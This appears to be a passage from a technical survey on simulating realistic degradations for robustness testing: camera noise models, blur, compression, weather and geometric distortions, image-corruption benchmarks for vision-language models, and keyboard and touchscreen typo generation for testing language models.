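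Recent work assumes realistic noise and tries to handle the differences between cameras. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) trains denoisers for the S24 phone's camera and a generic one for other cameras. The generic denoiser's training data is 40% real noisy photographs, 40% synthetic ones made with noise models from several cameras, and 20% clean ones. The synthetic noise is still heteroscedastic Gaussian. *Poisson2Gaussian* (2026) uses a neural network to make the noise more Gaussian before denoising, a similar idea to the equalising step in the Darmstadt tests.

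### Fitting a noise model to a camera

To find a and b for a camera, an engineer photographs an evenly lit blank surface twice at each of many exposures. Subtracting one shot in each pair from the other cancels the surface and the fixed pattern, leaving noise with twice the variance of the noise in a single shot. Halving that variance gives one point for each exposure on a graph of variance against mean brightness. The slope of a straight line fitted to the points is a, and its height at zero brightness is b. Noise recorded with the lens covered can replace the Gaussian read noise, and it includes long tails and row noise that the formula misses.

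Bhatt and Kaiser followed this procedure for two Sony cameras and for the main and telephoto cameras of an iPhone 11 Pro. One iPhone graph was almost perfectly straight (R² = 0.9995), but a straight line doesn't guarantee a correct model. As the ISO setting rose, the iPhone's estimated noise levelled off, which is physically impossible. Photographs of textured scenes at the same settings were noisy, but the blank surfaces came out smooth because the phone had been smoothing uniform areas even in its "raw" files. Apple's published noise profile for the phone had the same error. An iPhone 15 Pro's profile levelled off similarly.

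They corrected the models with 156 photographs of textured scenes. In tests with a recent denoiser, noise from the corrected models closed 54% to 64% of the PSNR gap between real noise and synthetic noise from the makers' profiles. The resulting dataset, SNIC, has more than 6,600 images of 30 scenes.

Calibration is harder without access to the camera. *YOND* (2025) estimates a and b from the noisy photograph alone. Natural scenes have few flat areas, so texture can inflate the estimated noise variance. To correct for this, the method first makes a rough denoised copy, then subtracts the copy's variance, which comes mostly from the scene, from the photograph's.

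A model can also learn the noise from examples. Abdelhamed and colleagues built Noise Flow, a normalising flow that turns simple Gaussian noise into realistic noise through a chain of reversible transformations. Running the chain backwards gives the model's exact probability density for any real noise sample, so they could train the model to make real samples as likely as possible. They obtained these samples by subtracting clean images from noisy ones in the smartphone dataset.

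They measured the fit by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p_i is the share of real noise values in bin i of a histogram and q_i is the share of simulated values, the divergence is

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i ÷ q_i),

which is zero when the histograms match. Fixed Gaussian noise scored 0.394, the phones' own noise profiles scored 0.052, and Noise Flow scored 0.008. For a sense of scale, if real and simulated noise were both Gaussian with mean zero, these figures would correspond to simulated standard deviations that were too large by a factor of 2.2, by 28% and by about 10%.

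Training on more realistic synthetic noise also improved denoising. DnCNN scored 44.99 dB after training on noise from the phones' profiles and 48.52 dB after training on noise from Noise Flow, which also beat training on real pairs of noisy and clean images. Abdelhamed and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of real pairs, whereas a noise model can generate unlimited new samples. The test favoured Noise Flow somewhat, because it had been trained on data from the same five phones that supplied the test images.

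Most of the improvement came from simple physics. A version with only the brightness formula, a gain for each ISO setting and a correction for each phone had a divergence of 0.010, and adding the flexible neural layers lowered it by just 0.002. For raw data, getting the parameters right for each camera seems to matter more than using an elaborate model.

A histogram doesn't record which pixel each value came from, so shuffling the noise among the pixels would leave the KL divergence unchanged, which is a serious weakness for finished pictures. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) applies normalizing flows to finished pictures and reports both likelihood and KL divergence. *NM-FlowGAN* (2023) argues that flows struggle with spatial correlation because every layer has to be reversible. It adds a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator against a second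 network trained to distinguish its output from real data.

### Unprocessing a finished picture

Most image datasets contain only processed images. Adding a·x + b noise to these directly would be wrong, because the formula describes raw data. Brooks and colleagues estimate the raw data from the processed image, a method they call unprocessing, and add the noise to that estimate. Anyone making a test set can do the same and then process the noisy result again.

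1. Blur the picture slightly and halve its width and height, to reduce the noise and compression damage that it already has.
2. Undo the tone curve. For y = 3x² − 2x³, the inverse is x = 1/2 − sin(arcsin(1 − 2y) ÷ 3).
3. Undo gamma compression by raising each value to the power 2.2.
4. Undo colour correction with the inverse of a camera's colour matrix. Brooks and colleagues used random blends of the matrices of the four Darmstadt cameras.
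5. Undo the brightness and colour gains. Plain division would darken the white areas and leave almost no saturated pixels, so their formula bends near the top of the scale to keep white areas white.
6. Keep one colour at each pixel, following the sensor's filter pattern.
7. Choose a and b, add noise with variance a·x + b, and clip the result.
8. Apply the gains, demosaicing, colour correction, gamma, tone curve and compression in the forward direction.

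For example, a mid-grey pixel with a finished value of 0.5 is still 0.5 after step 2 and becomes 0.218 after step 3. Dividing by a typical brightness gain of 1.25 gives 0.174. With a = 0.001 and b = 10⁻⁶, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.000175, or 0.013. Reapplying the brightness gain, gamma and tone curve multiplies the standard deviation by 1.25, 1.04 and 1.5, which gives about 6.6 levels out of 255 for a green value that the sensor measured directly.

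Setting the noise severity with a keeps the severity physically meaningful. Brooks and colleagues drew a uniformly on a log scale from 0.0001 to 0.012, so a saturated pixel holds from 10,000 electrons down to about 83. They drew b from a range that depends on a, because both rise with the ISO setting.

Their tests support using the method for denoising. Skipping the unprocessing steps lowered the score on finished Darmstadt pictures from 40.35 dB to 39.02 dB, and a much larger network recovered only 0.33 dB of the loss. The inverse is still a guess for any particular picture. It can't restore detail that compression or clipping has destroyed, and Brooks and colleagues don't try to undo tone adjustments that vary across the picture. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) instead trains a single reversible network to render raw data and recover it, but the network needs raw photographs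 for training.

Adding noise to a picture also requires accounting for the noise already in it. *Rawgment* (2022), which adds noise to raw photographs to train recognition models, uses Gaussian noise because independent Gaussians add up to a Gaussian whose variance is the sum of theirs. Darkening a photograph tenfold to imitate dim light reduces a signal of 10,000 electrons to 1,000. With a read noise of 5 electrons, the original variance of 10,025 shrinks a hundredfold, to about 100. A real exposure at 1,000 electrons would have a variance of 1,025, so the variance to add is 925. Adding the full 1,025 would make the variance about 10% too high, and the excess would be larger for a smaller change in brightness.

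## Blur, compression and other image degradations

Sensor noise adds random errors to a picture, but most other damage to photographs mixes, moves or discards the original content. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, fog hides distant objects and tilting the camera moves everything in the frame.

### Blur as convolution

A blurred pixel is a weighted average of the sharp pixels around it. Along one row of an image,

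y(i) = Σ k(j) x(i − j),

where x is the sharp row, y is the blurred one and k is the kernel, a list of weights that add up to 1. This operation is a convolution. With a uniform kernel three pixels long, the brightness values 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90 become 0, 0, 30, 60, 90, 90. The flat areas keep their values and the sharp edge turns into a ramp.

The kernel's shape depends on the cause of the blur. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc, roughly the shape of its aperture. The disc grows with distance from the plane in focus, so a portrait can have a sharp face in front of blurred trees. With camera shake, the kernel traces the path of the image across the sensor during the exposure, usually a short, crooked line. If the camera also rotates, the kernel varies across the frame. A roll of 0.2 degrees smears a corner 2,500 pixels from the centre by about 9 pixels and leaves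 the centre sharp. The kernel also varies when something in the scene moves. If a cyclist rides past a steady camera, her motion blurs her but not the street behind her, and the two mix along her outline.

Blur still fits the definition of a corruption as a conditional distribution, but the randomness is in the kernel, so a single random draw can affect every pixel.

### Why blur is not noise

Vertical stripes with brightness 128 + 40 cos(2πx/9) on the usual 0–255 scale repeat every 9 pixels. Blurring the image sideways with a uniform kernel 9 pixels long averages over exactly one full cycle at every position, so the bright and dark parts cancel and every pixel becomes 128. No later processing can recover the stripes from the blurred image alone, because a plain grey wall would have produced the same result.

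The mean squared error is the average of the squared stripe pattern, 40² ÷ 2 = 800. Gaussian noise with a variance of 800 gives the same error, so both pictures have a PSNR of 19.1 dB. The noise has a standard deviation of about 28, not much less than the height of the stripes. But all the pixels in a column have the same true brightness, so averaging 100 of them reduces the standard deviation to about 2.8, and the stripes reappear clearly.

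Stripes of other widths fare differently. If the pattern repeats every P pixels, the 9-pixel kernel multiplies its contrast by

sin(9π/P) ÷ (9 sin(π/P)).

This gives 0.90 for stripes that repeat every 36 pixels, 0.64 for 18 pixels, zero for 9 pixels and −0.22 for 6 pixels. The minus sign means light and dark stripes swap places. A deblurring program that knows the kernel can multiply the 6-pixel stripes by −4.5 to restore them, though this amplifies any sensor noise by the same factor. It cannot restore the 9-pixel stripes, because it would have to divide by zero. A neural network can fill in plausible detail there, but only by guessing from other pictures.

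### Simulating blur on linear light

A sensor adds up light during the exposure, and the camera then applies gamma compression and other processing. Many blur simulations average finished pictures instead. *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022) points out that this treats the camera's processing as if it were linear. Suppose a pixel sees white for half the exposure and black for the other half. It collects half the light, which gamma compression turns into 186 out of 255. Averaging the finished values gives 128, which is much too dark.

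Highlights cause a larger error. Suppose a distant street lamp covers one pixel and is 50 times brighter than the sensor can record, and shake spreads its light over 20 pixels. Each pixel receives 2.5 times its limit, so the photograph shows a pure white streak. If a simulation starts from a sharp photograph, the sensor has already clipped the lamp to white. Spreading that clipped value over 20 pixels gives each one 5% of full brightness, or 65 out of 255 after gamma compression, so the simulated streak is a dim grey. The simulation has to apply the blur before the clipping. *Deep Richardson-Lucy Deconvolution for Low-Light Image Deblurring* (2023) describes deblurring methods that add a clipping function to the blur equation for this reason, and Anger, Delbracio and Facciolo (2018), in *Modeling Realistic Degradations in Non-blind Deconvolution*, also model noise, rounding and gamma.

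In *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much each step in synthesizing blur contributes to deblurring performance. They built a device with two cameras behind one lens. One camera took a blurred photograph with an exposure of 0.1 seconds while the other took nine sharp ones of 0.005 seconds each. They averaged the sharp frames in various ways, trained the same deblurring network on each result, and tested it on real blurred photographs.

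| Training images | PSNR on all test images (dB) | PSNR on images with clipped highlights (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished frames, averaged | 30.12 | 28.67 |
| Frames averaged on linear light | 30.90 | 29.60 |
| The same, with interpolated frames and Gaussian noise | 31.77 | 30.28 |
| The same, with clipped highlights added | 31.83 | 30.47 |
| The same, with realistic sensor noise and camera processing | 32.06 | 30.74 |
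| Real blurred photographs | 32.53 | 31.20 |

The interpolated frames fill the time gaps between the nine exposures, which would otherwise leave a row of faint copies instead of a smooth smear. Without added noise, the interpolated frames made the network worse (30.20 dB), because averaging 65 frames removes nearly all the noise a real photograph would have.

Simulating clipped highlights added little in these outdoor scenes, but it raised the score from 29.17 to 29.95 dB on a separate set of low-light photographs. The simulation is crude because the sharp frames don't record how bright a lamp really was. Rim and colleagues find pixels that were fully white in some of the sharp frames, brighten them by a random amount and clip the result.

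### Compression, low light, weather and geometry

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to a whole number. In the most common implementation, the step for the finest pattern is 40 at quality 80 and 99 at quality 50. A pattern of strength 45 is therefore stored as 1 and restored as 40 at quality 80, but disappears at quality 50. When most fine patterns in a block disappear, the block becomes a smooth patch that no longer lines up with its neighbours, and a grid of squares becomes visible. Sharp edges also acquire faint ripples within their blocks. These errors are deterministic, and saving the picture again with the same settings changes almost nothing, whereas adding independent noise of the same strength a second time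 would double the noise variance.

Photographs taken in low light can be dark, noisy and blurred at once, so testing each fault separately misses the combination. In a dark room the camera may lengthen the exposure, which adds motion blur. Darkening a finished picture tenfold in software leaves only about 26 of the 256 brightness levels but, as with raw photographs, the result has less noise than a real dim exposure.

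Fog follows a simple formula. If a fraction t of the light from an object reaches the camera,

observed brightness = t × object + (1 − t) × fog,

and t shrinks exponentially with distance. If a car 50 metres away keeps half its contrast, one 200 metres away keeps a sixteenth. The fog in ImageNet-C instead comes from an algorithm that draws random clouds, with no information about distance, so it can cover a nearby dog as thickly as the hills behind it. Rain and snow hide parts of the scene. A large raindrop falls about 9 cm in a hundredth of a second, so it appears as a streak, while a drop on the lens is too close to be in focus and blurs a fixed patch of the frame.

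Geometric changes leave most values correct but put them in the wrong place:

x′(u) = x(u + d(u)),

where u is a position and d(u) is the displacement there. A constant d shifts the whole picture, and a d that varies smoothly bends straight lines, as in the "elastic" distortions of many benchmarks. Squared error is a poor measure of such changes. Shifting a fine black-and-white chequerboard by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, the largest possible error, yet it looks like the same chequerboard. Most displacements also land between pixels, so the program has to average neighbours, which adds a little blur.

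### Persistence in video

In video, a fault usually lasts for many frames. Focus stays wrong until the autofocus corrects it, a scene stays overexposed while the camera adjusts, and a raindrop stays on the lens. Video compression stores most frames as changes from earlier ones, so a damaged patch can persist until the next complete frame.

Suppose a camera is out of focus 10% of the time. If a simulator blurs each frame independently with probability 0.1, a ten-frame clip has a one in ten billion chance of being entirely blurred, so a model can nearly always find a sharp frame. But if each spell of bad focus lasts several seconds, nearly 10% of ten-frame clips have no sharp frame.

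Exposure errors drift rather than switch on and off. One way to simulate them is

e(t) = 0.95 e(t − 1) + 0.31 z(t),

where e(t) is the error in frame t and z(t) is a fresh random number with the same standard deviation as e. Averaging 30 frames reduces the typical error by only 20%, compared with 82% if the errors were independent. By this measure the 30 frames are worth about 1.6 independent ones. The same approach can make the length and direction of a blur kernel drift smoothly.

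Hendrycks and Dietterich took a step towards this with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C. It turns still pictures into sequences of more than 30 frames. Most perturbations, such as a slow rotation or zoom, build on the previous frame, but the noise sequences add new noise to the original picture in each frame. The main score is how often a classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next. For ResNet-18, a standard network, it was 15.6% when the picture slowly changed in size, or four to five changes in a 30-frame sequence. However, the sequences are edited still pictures and don't reproduce a camera's focus or exposure errors.

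### ImageNet-C as the template

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition. They fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse (a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

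With five severity levels each, this makes 75 test conditions. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by that of AlexNet, an early neural network from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over five severities) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruption types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and the later ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. ResNet-50 scored 57% for brightness but 89% for frosted glass. Much of the improvement came from better accuracy on clean pictures. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

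The benchmark's 15 test corruptions are not meant for training. It provides four others for development, including lens spatter and Gaussian blur. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) notes that the benchmark has no occlusions, translations or rotations.

Later suites kept the grid of corruption types and severities but changed the models and tasks. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the grid to models that answer questions about pictures. *CLEAR* (2026) applies 16 corruptions at three severities to the images in six question sets, producing 48 damaged versions of each image. *R-Bench* (2024) is instead meant to model the full chain of real-world corruption.

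### VLM-RobustBench

In March 2026, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini) extended the template to 49 distortions, which it calls augmentations. Of these, 42 have low, middle and high severities. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down or inverting its colours, are either on or off, which gives 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 corrupted settings in total.

They tested 11 vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results cover nine of these models, which answered without writing out their reasoning. The questions were 869 from MMBench, which mostly tests what a model can see, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires specialist knowledge and reasoning. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so damage to the picture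 can lower accuracy much less on MMMU-Pro.

The table shows some of the largest average losses on MMBench. The first three are averages of the results for individual models or families.

| Distortion | Severity | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement by interpolation | High | 31 |
| Elastic distortion | High | 25 |
| Zoom blur | High | 12 |
| Upside-down picture | On | 10.3 |
| Inverted colours | On | 10.1 |
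| Frosted glass blur | Low | 8.1 |
| Mirror image | On | 6.9 |

JPEG compression at quality 20, the harshest setting, lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points and the InternVL models' by 0.6. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that this is because most of the models divide a picture into small patches, and elastic distortion and frosted glass scramble the structure within a patch, while darkening or compression largely preserves it. They didn't test this explanation directly.

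Some of the largest losses may have causes other than degraded image quality. Enlarging a picture by interpolation removes nothing from it, so the loss may come from how a model's software then shrinks or cuts up the oversized picture. That would be a serious fault in a product, but cameras don't cause it. Flipping a picture or inverting its colours can change the correct answer to a question while the answer key stays the same. A model that correctly says which object is on the left of the altered picture, or what colour a bus in it is, will then be marked wrong.

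On average, damage increased with visual severity. Corruptions at low, middle and high severity removed 1.6%, 4.0% and 9.7% of the benefit that models got from the picture on MMBench. The order was less reliable within a single distortion. A milder setting did more damage than the next one up for 30% of the combinations of model and distortion on MMBench, and for 56% on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect and there were no ties, about 83% would break the order, because only one of the six possible orders of the three levels is correct.

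Saxena and colleagues say that these violations reflect true model behaviour because the corruptions are deterministic. Repeating the test would give the same result, but a different sample of questions might not. At low severity on MMMU-Pro, 2.16% of answers changed from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.9 for one model and one corruption tested on 532 questions, so many of the violations could be due to chance.

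Frosted glass blur is a more convincing exception. It lowered the InternVL models' scores by 9.8 points at low severity, 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. This corruption normally swaps nearby pixels at random and smooths the picture. Only the amount of smoothing is listed as changing with severity, so the stronger versions may hide the jagged edges that the swaps create. If so, the severity scale doesn't reflect how much the blur harms these models.

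Comparisons between types of degradation are harder to interpret. The paper contrasts low-severity frosted glass with its strongest darkening, which lowered scores by only 1.6 points, but the two severity scales have no common measure. The darkening figure is also doubtful because other results in the paper disagree with one another. The paper reports that darkening lowered the Qwen models' scores by 3.99 points on average, yet only about 3.1% of their answers changed from right to wrong.

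Corrupting an image sometimes improves a model's performance. Qwen3-VL-4B did better on MMMU-Pro in 74% of the corrupted settings than with clean images, although having the image at all raised its score by only 7.1 points. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also found that degraded images can improve performance. Accuracy alone can hide such changes, so *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (2025) tries to address this weakness with a score sensitive to the structure of a model's predictions.

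The ICML 2026 version of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and still reports that visual severity only weakly predicts difficulty.

### A benchmark with a different ranking

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, ICCV 2025) introduces MLLM-IC, a benchmark that combines 40 corruptions with 34 capabilities, such as recognising objects or judging their positions. It has five severity levels, and for many corruptions the highest is the strongest at which people can still recognise the picture.

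The supplement to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* gives results for 11 models on a smaller version of the test. Average accuracy fell from 65.0% on clean pictures to 60.1% on corrupted ones. Blur lowered accuracy the most, by 9.9 points, followed by compression at 8.8. Geometric changes had the smallest effect, at 1.1 points. This looks like the opposite of what Saxena and colleagues found.

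The benchmarks disagree partly because they categorize distortions differently. MLLM-IC's geometric group applies one transformation to the whole image, while local distortions belong to a separate "shape" group, which lowered performance by 5.7 points. In VLM-RobustBench, too, elastic distortion caused most of the severe geometric damage, and ordinary rotation rarely ranked among the worst corruptions. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* also ranks elastic distortion, zoom blur, rain and shot noise among the most harmful of 18 corruptions.

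The results for compression are harder to reconcile. MLLM-IC includes older models, but their age does not fully explain the difference, because the three models that scored highest on clean pictures lost between 9 and 13 points under compression. Harsher compression settings are a more likely cause. A ranking of corruptions therefore depends on the severity chosen for each, and a claim that models cope well with compression is incomplete without the amount of compression.

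## Typing errors and other noise in text

A letter is either right or wrong, whereas a pixel can be slightly too bright, so noise in text can't be a small random number added to each letter. Which wrong letter is likely depends on how the text was produced, not on alphabetical order. Typing, scanning, speech recognition and not knowing how to spell a word each produce different errors.

### What the fingers do

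Studies of typing usually distinguish four errors. In the word "garden", they might look like this:

- Replacement ("gatden"): a finger lands on the key next to the right one.
- Insertion ("gardfen"): a finger catches a neighbouring key as well as the right one, or presses the right one twice.
- Deletion ("gaden"): a finger misses or presses too lightly, or the typist forgets the letter.
- Transposition ("gardne"): the fingers press the right keys in the wrong order.

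Keyboard layout largely determines which letters appear in replacements and insertions. Transpositions depend partly on which hand and finger type each letter. A trained typist uses the left hand for the first five letters of "garden" and the right hand for the *n*, so the right hand can wait above its key and press it too early. The *d* and the *e* are less likely to change places, because the same finger types both.

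*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports on 168,960 volunteers who each copied 15 English sentences, nearly all using desktop or laptop keyboards. In a subsample of 783 people, replacements were the most common error, at 1.65%, followed by deletions at 0.80% and insertions at 0.67%. The software that sorted the errors had no category for transpositions, so it had to count a swap such as "teh" for "the" as two other errors.

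The mix of errors depends on the typist. Older studies of professional typists on typewriters found more insertions and deletions than replacements. Among the volunteers, the slowest tenth had a replacement rate of 3.72%, compared with 0.84% for the fastest tenth. The two groups' insertion rates were much closer, at 0.80% and 0.50%. Dhakal and colleagues suggest that people make replacements when they have a poor sense of where their fingers are.

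Speed probably matters more for transpositions. The fastest typists pressed a key every 122 milliseconds on average, and most of them pressed the next key before releasing the last one in 40% to 70% of keystrokes. A finger that moves an eighth of a second too early reverses two letters at that pace, but it would have to move almost half a second too early for a slow typist, who averages 481 milliseconds per key.

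Typists correct most of these errors. The volunteers used the backspace or delete key for 6.3% of their keypresses, and only 1.17% of the characters in their finished sentences were wrong. A language model usually receives the finished text, so a simulation should imitate the errors people leave in, which may be a different mix from all the errors they make.

### Touchscreens and autocorrect

On a phone, the fingertip hides the key and touches an area rather than a point. Suppose keys are 6 mm wide and taps scatter sideways around the key's centre in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm. A tap hits the wrong key if it is more than 3 mm off, which happens 4.6% of the time. If the typist hurries and the standard deviation grows to 2 mm, the rate rises to 13%. But landing two keys away requires an error of 9 mm, which even the hurried typist makes only about once in 150,000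 taps.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, built a simulated phone user called Typoist, with limited eyesight, an inaccurate finger and an imperfect memory. Its scatter depends on its speed through the formula

(y − y₀)^(1−k) × (x − x₀)^k = F,

where x is the time a movement takes, y is the standard deviation of the landing points, x₀ and y₀ are their lower limits, and F is smaller for a more accurate person. If k is 0.5, halving the time above its minimum doubles the scatter above its minimum. The chance of an accidental double tap or a swap also rises with speed, and the chance of forgetting a letter rises with the time since the simulated user last checked the text.

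Shi and colleagues tested Typoist using error rates from earlier studies of people who typed on touchscreens without correcting their mistakes. The groups in these studies are small, but they differ so much that no single mix of errors could represent them all.

| Group | Replacement | Insertion | Deletion | Transposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 young adults | 3.47% | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| 8 people with Parkinson's disease | 12.38% | 6.63% | 1.13% | 0.69% |
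| 15 people aged 67 to 89 | 5.80% | 4.60% | 10.80% | 0.00% |

The oldest group's errors were mostly omitted letters, which researchers attribute mainly to forgetting. People with Parkinson's disease made many insertions, because tremor leads to double taps. Typoist reproduced the young adults' rates fairly well but made far too few insertions for the other two groups (0.48% for the oldest).

Autocorrect seems to change the kind of errors left in text more than their number. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports a copying test of 37,370 phone users, who left 2.34% of characters wrong, twice the rate on physical keyboards. Replacements made up 55.6% of these errors, deletions 33.3% and insertions 11.1%. People who used only autocorrect left about as many errors (2.4%) as people who used no typing aids (2.3%), but typed 43 words a minute instead of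 35. Perhaps they typed less carefully because they relied on the software. However, they had chosen their own settings, so fast typists may just prefer autocorrect.

When autocorrect makes a mistake, it usually leaves a correctly spelled word that the typist didn't intend. A phone may change "Ana" to "And", for example, and a spelling checker won't catch the error. Names, slang and other rare words are most at risk. Only about 1% to 2% of the words in the copying test were outside a standard vocabulary, whereas Palin and colleagues cite a figure of more than 20% for Twitter. Autocorrect may therefore introduce more errors in private messages than it did in the test.

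### Scanned and transcribed text

Software that reads scanned pages confuses letters that look alike. It may read *rn* as *m*, which turns "modern" into "modem", or *cl* as *d*, which turns "clear" into "dear". It also confuses the letter *l* with the digit 1, although their keys are far apart on a keyboard. In books printed before about 1800, it often reads the long *s* (ſ) as an *f*. These errors tend to repeat, because a typeface in which *r* and *n* nearly touch causes the same mistake on every page. They also cluster, because a stain or a fold can spoil several lines at once. Simulated typing errors don't reproduce this repetition or clustering if they are drawn independently for each word.

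Speech recognition software confuses words that sound alike. It normally writes words that it knows, so its mistakes are correctly spelled: "their" for "there", or "an ice cream" for "a nice cream". The usual measure of these mistakes is the word error rate,

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript.

This treats all words as equally important. If a doctor dictates "the patient has no known allergies" and the software runs "no" and "known" together, the transcript reads "the patient has known allergies". One missing word in six is an error rate of 17%, but the sentence now means the opposite. Replacing random letters would never produce such an error. (Its acoustic causes, such as echo and background noise, belong with the noise topology of audio.)

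People typically type Chinese by entering the sound of a word in Latin letters and choosing the characters from a list, so a slip can produce a correctly written but wrong word that sounds like the intended one.

### How MulTypo generates typos

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, introduced MulTypo, a program that imitates typing on physical keyboards in 12 languages. It takes a text and a typo rate as input.

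1. It multiplies the number of words by the typo rate and rounds the result to get the number of typos.
2. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. It skips one-letter words and anything containing a digit or a number word such as "three", so that a typo can't change the correct answer to an arithmetic problem.
3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with evenly spaced weights in between. In a five-letter word, the probabilities are 0%, 17%, 22%, 28% and 33%.
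4. It picks an error: insertion with a probability of 15.25%, or replacement, deletion or transposition with 28.25% each.
5. It applies the error. Replacements and insertions use only the keys directly to the left and right, in the same row. A transposition goes ahead only if different hands type the two characters. If the error is impossible or changes nothing, the program tries another type on the same word.
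6. It halves that word's weight, which spreads the typos out, and repeats the process until it has made enough typos or run out of attempts.

MulTypo defines neighbouring keys more strictly than MultiBench. It allows only *s* to replace the *a* in "cat", whereas MultiBench also allows *q*, *w* and *z*.

Weighting by the square root of word length makes a ten-letter word about 1.4 times as likely to get a typo as a five-letter word, reflecting evidence that longer words contain more typos. Replacing each letter with a probability of 10% damages 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% of ten-letter words (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In a text with equal numbers of both, MulTypo at 10% would damage only about 8% of the five-letter words and 12% of the ten-letter words. Two papers can therefore both report results at "10% noise" when one has damaged about five times as many words as the other.

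MulTypo's choice of keys is more realistic than its mix of errors. It makes as many transpositions as replacements, but only about 2% of errors in the touchscreen data for young adults were transpositions. Transpositions may well be more common on physical keyboards, where both hands work quickly. Still, just over half the errors that Dhakal and colleagues counted on physical keyboards were replacements, compared with only 28% of MulTypo's errors.

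### Whether people find the typos natural

Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge whether 30 sentences with typing errors looked natural. Half contained errors generated by MulTypo, which takes the keyboard layout into account, and half contained the same four types of error generated without regard to layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the 15 others. In German, the averages were 8.9 and 5.3. The results table covers 12 languages, although the accompanying text describes only seven. The difference was statistically significant for every language in the table except Arabic, where the averages were 6.0 for MulTypo and 6.6 for the others.

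The instructions partly revealed the expected answer by defining natural typos as realistic mistakes on a physical keyboard and giving errors influenced by the layout or by adjacent keys as an example. The ratings therefore show that people could recognise the keyboard pattern, but not that they would have chosen it unprompted as a sign of human typing. An additional test with Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge has the same weakness because it used the same instructions. Two-thirds of the sentences had typo rates of 40% or 70%, which few real messages reach, and people judged such sentences less natural whichever program had made the errors.

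### How 18 models coped

Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models, with three sizes each from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, before and after training to follow instructions. The largest has 13 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the much larger commercial models. The typos were in the questions and worked examples, but not in the task instructions.

Typos affected some tasks more than others. At a typo rate of 10%, the instruction-trained Qwen models fell from just over 50 to about 45 on Belebele, a reading comprehension test. Their scores hardly changed on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematics problems, the Qwen models' accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% when the typo rate reached 70%. A single misread word can ruin a calculation, but a reader can often judge how two sentences are related from the words that survive.

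Larger models generally lost less of their average score, though not in every family. With 10% typos, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% and the largest lost 3.7%. For Qwen, the losses were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores but didn't make them more robust, and neither did adding more worked examples.

The results also varied by language. At 10% typos, the Gemma models lost 11.9% of their score in Russian and the Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali. English was the most robust language for only two of the three families, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as consistently the most robust. The Qwen models lost 5.6% in English, more than in French, German or Russian. The Gemma models did slightly better in English with typos than without them, probably by chance, which suggests how uncertain these small differences are.

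### Keyboard-like typos against layout-blind ones

In the same study, two models with 4 billion parameters each coped better with MulTypo's typos than with typos that ignore keyboard layout. For Qwen3-4B, the difference was significant at every typo rate on reading comprehension and mathematics, only at the 70% rate on translation, and at no rate on XNLI or the general knowledge test.

Zhao and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models have seen many real typos in their training data, which would make keyboard-like errors more familiar. Another possibility is that the layout-blind typos damaged numbers, which MulTypo spares. That would help explain why mathematics showed the largest gap.

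For the other model, Gemma-3-4B, they added a third source of errors, WikiTypos, which is a collection of real edits from Wikipedia. The table shows Gemma's mathematics scores.

| Typo rate | Layout-blind | WikiTypos | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

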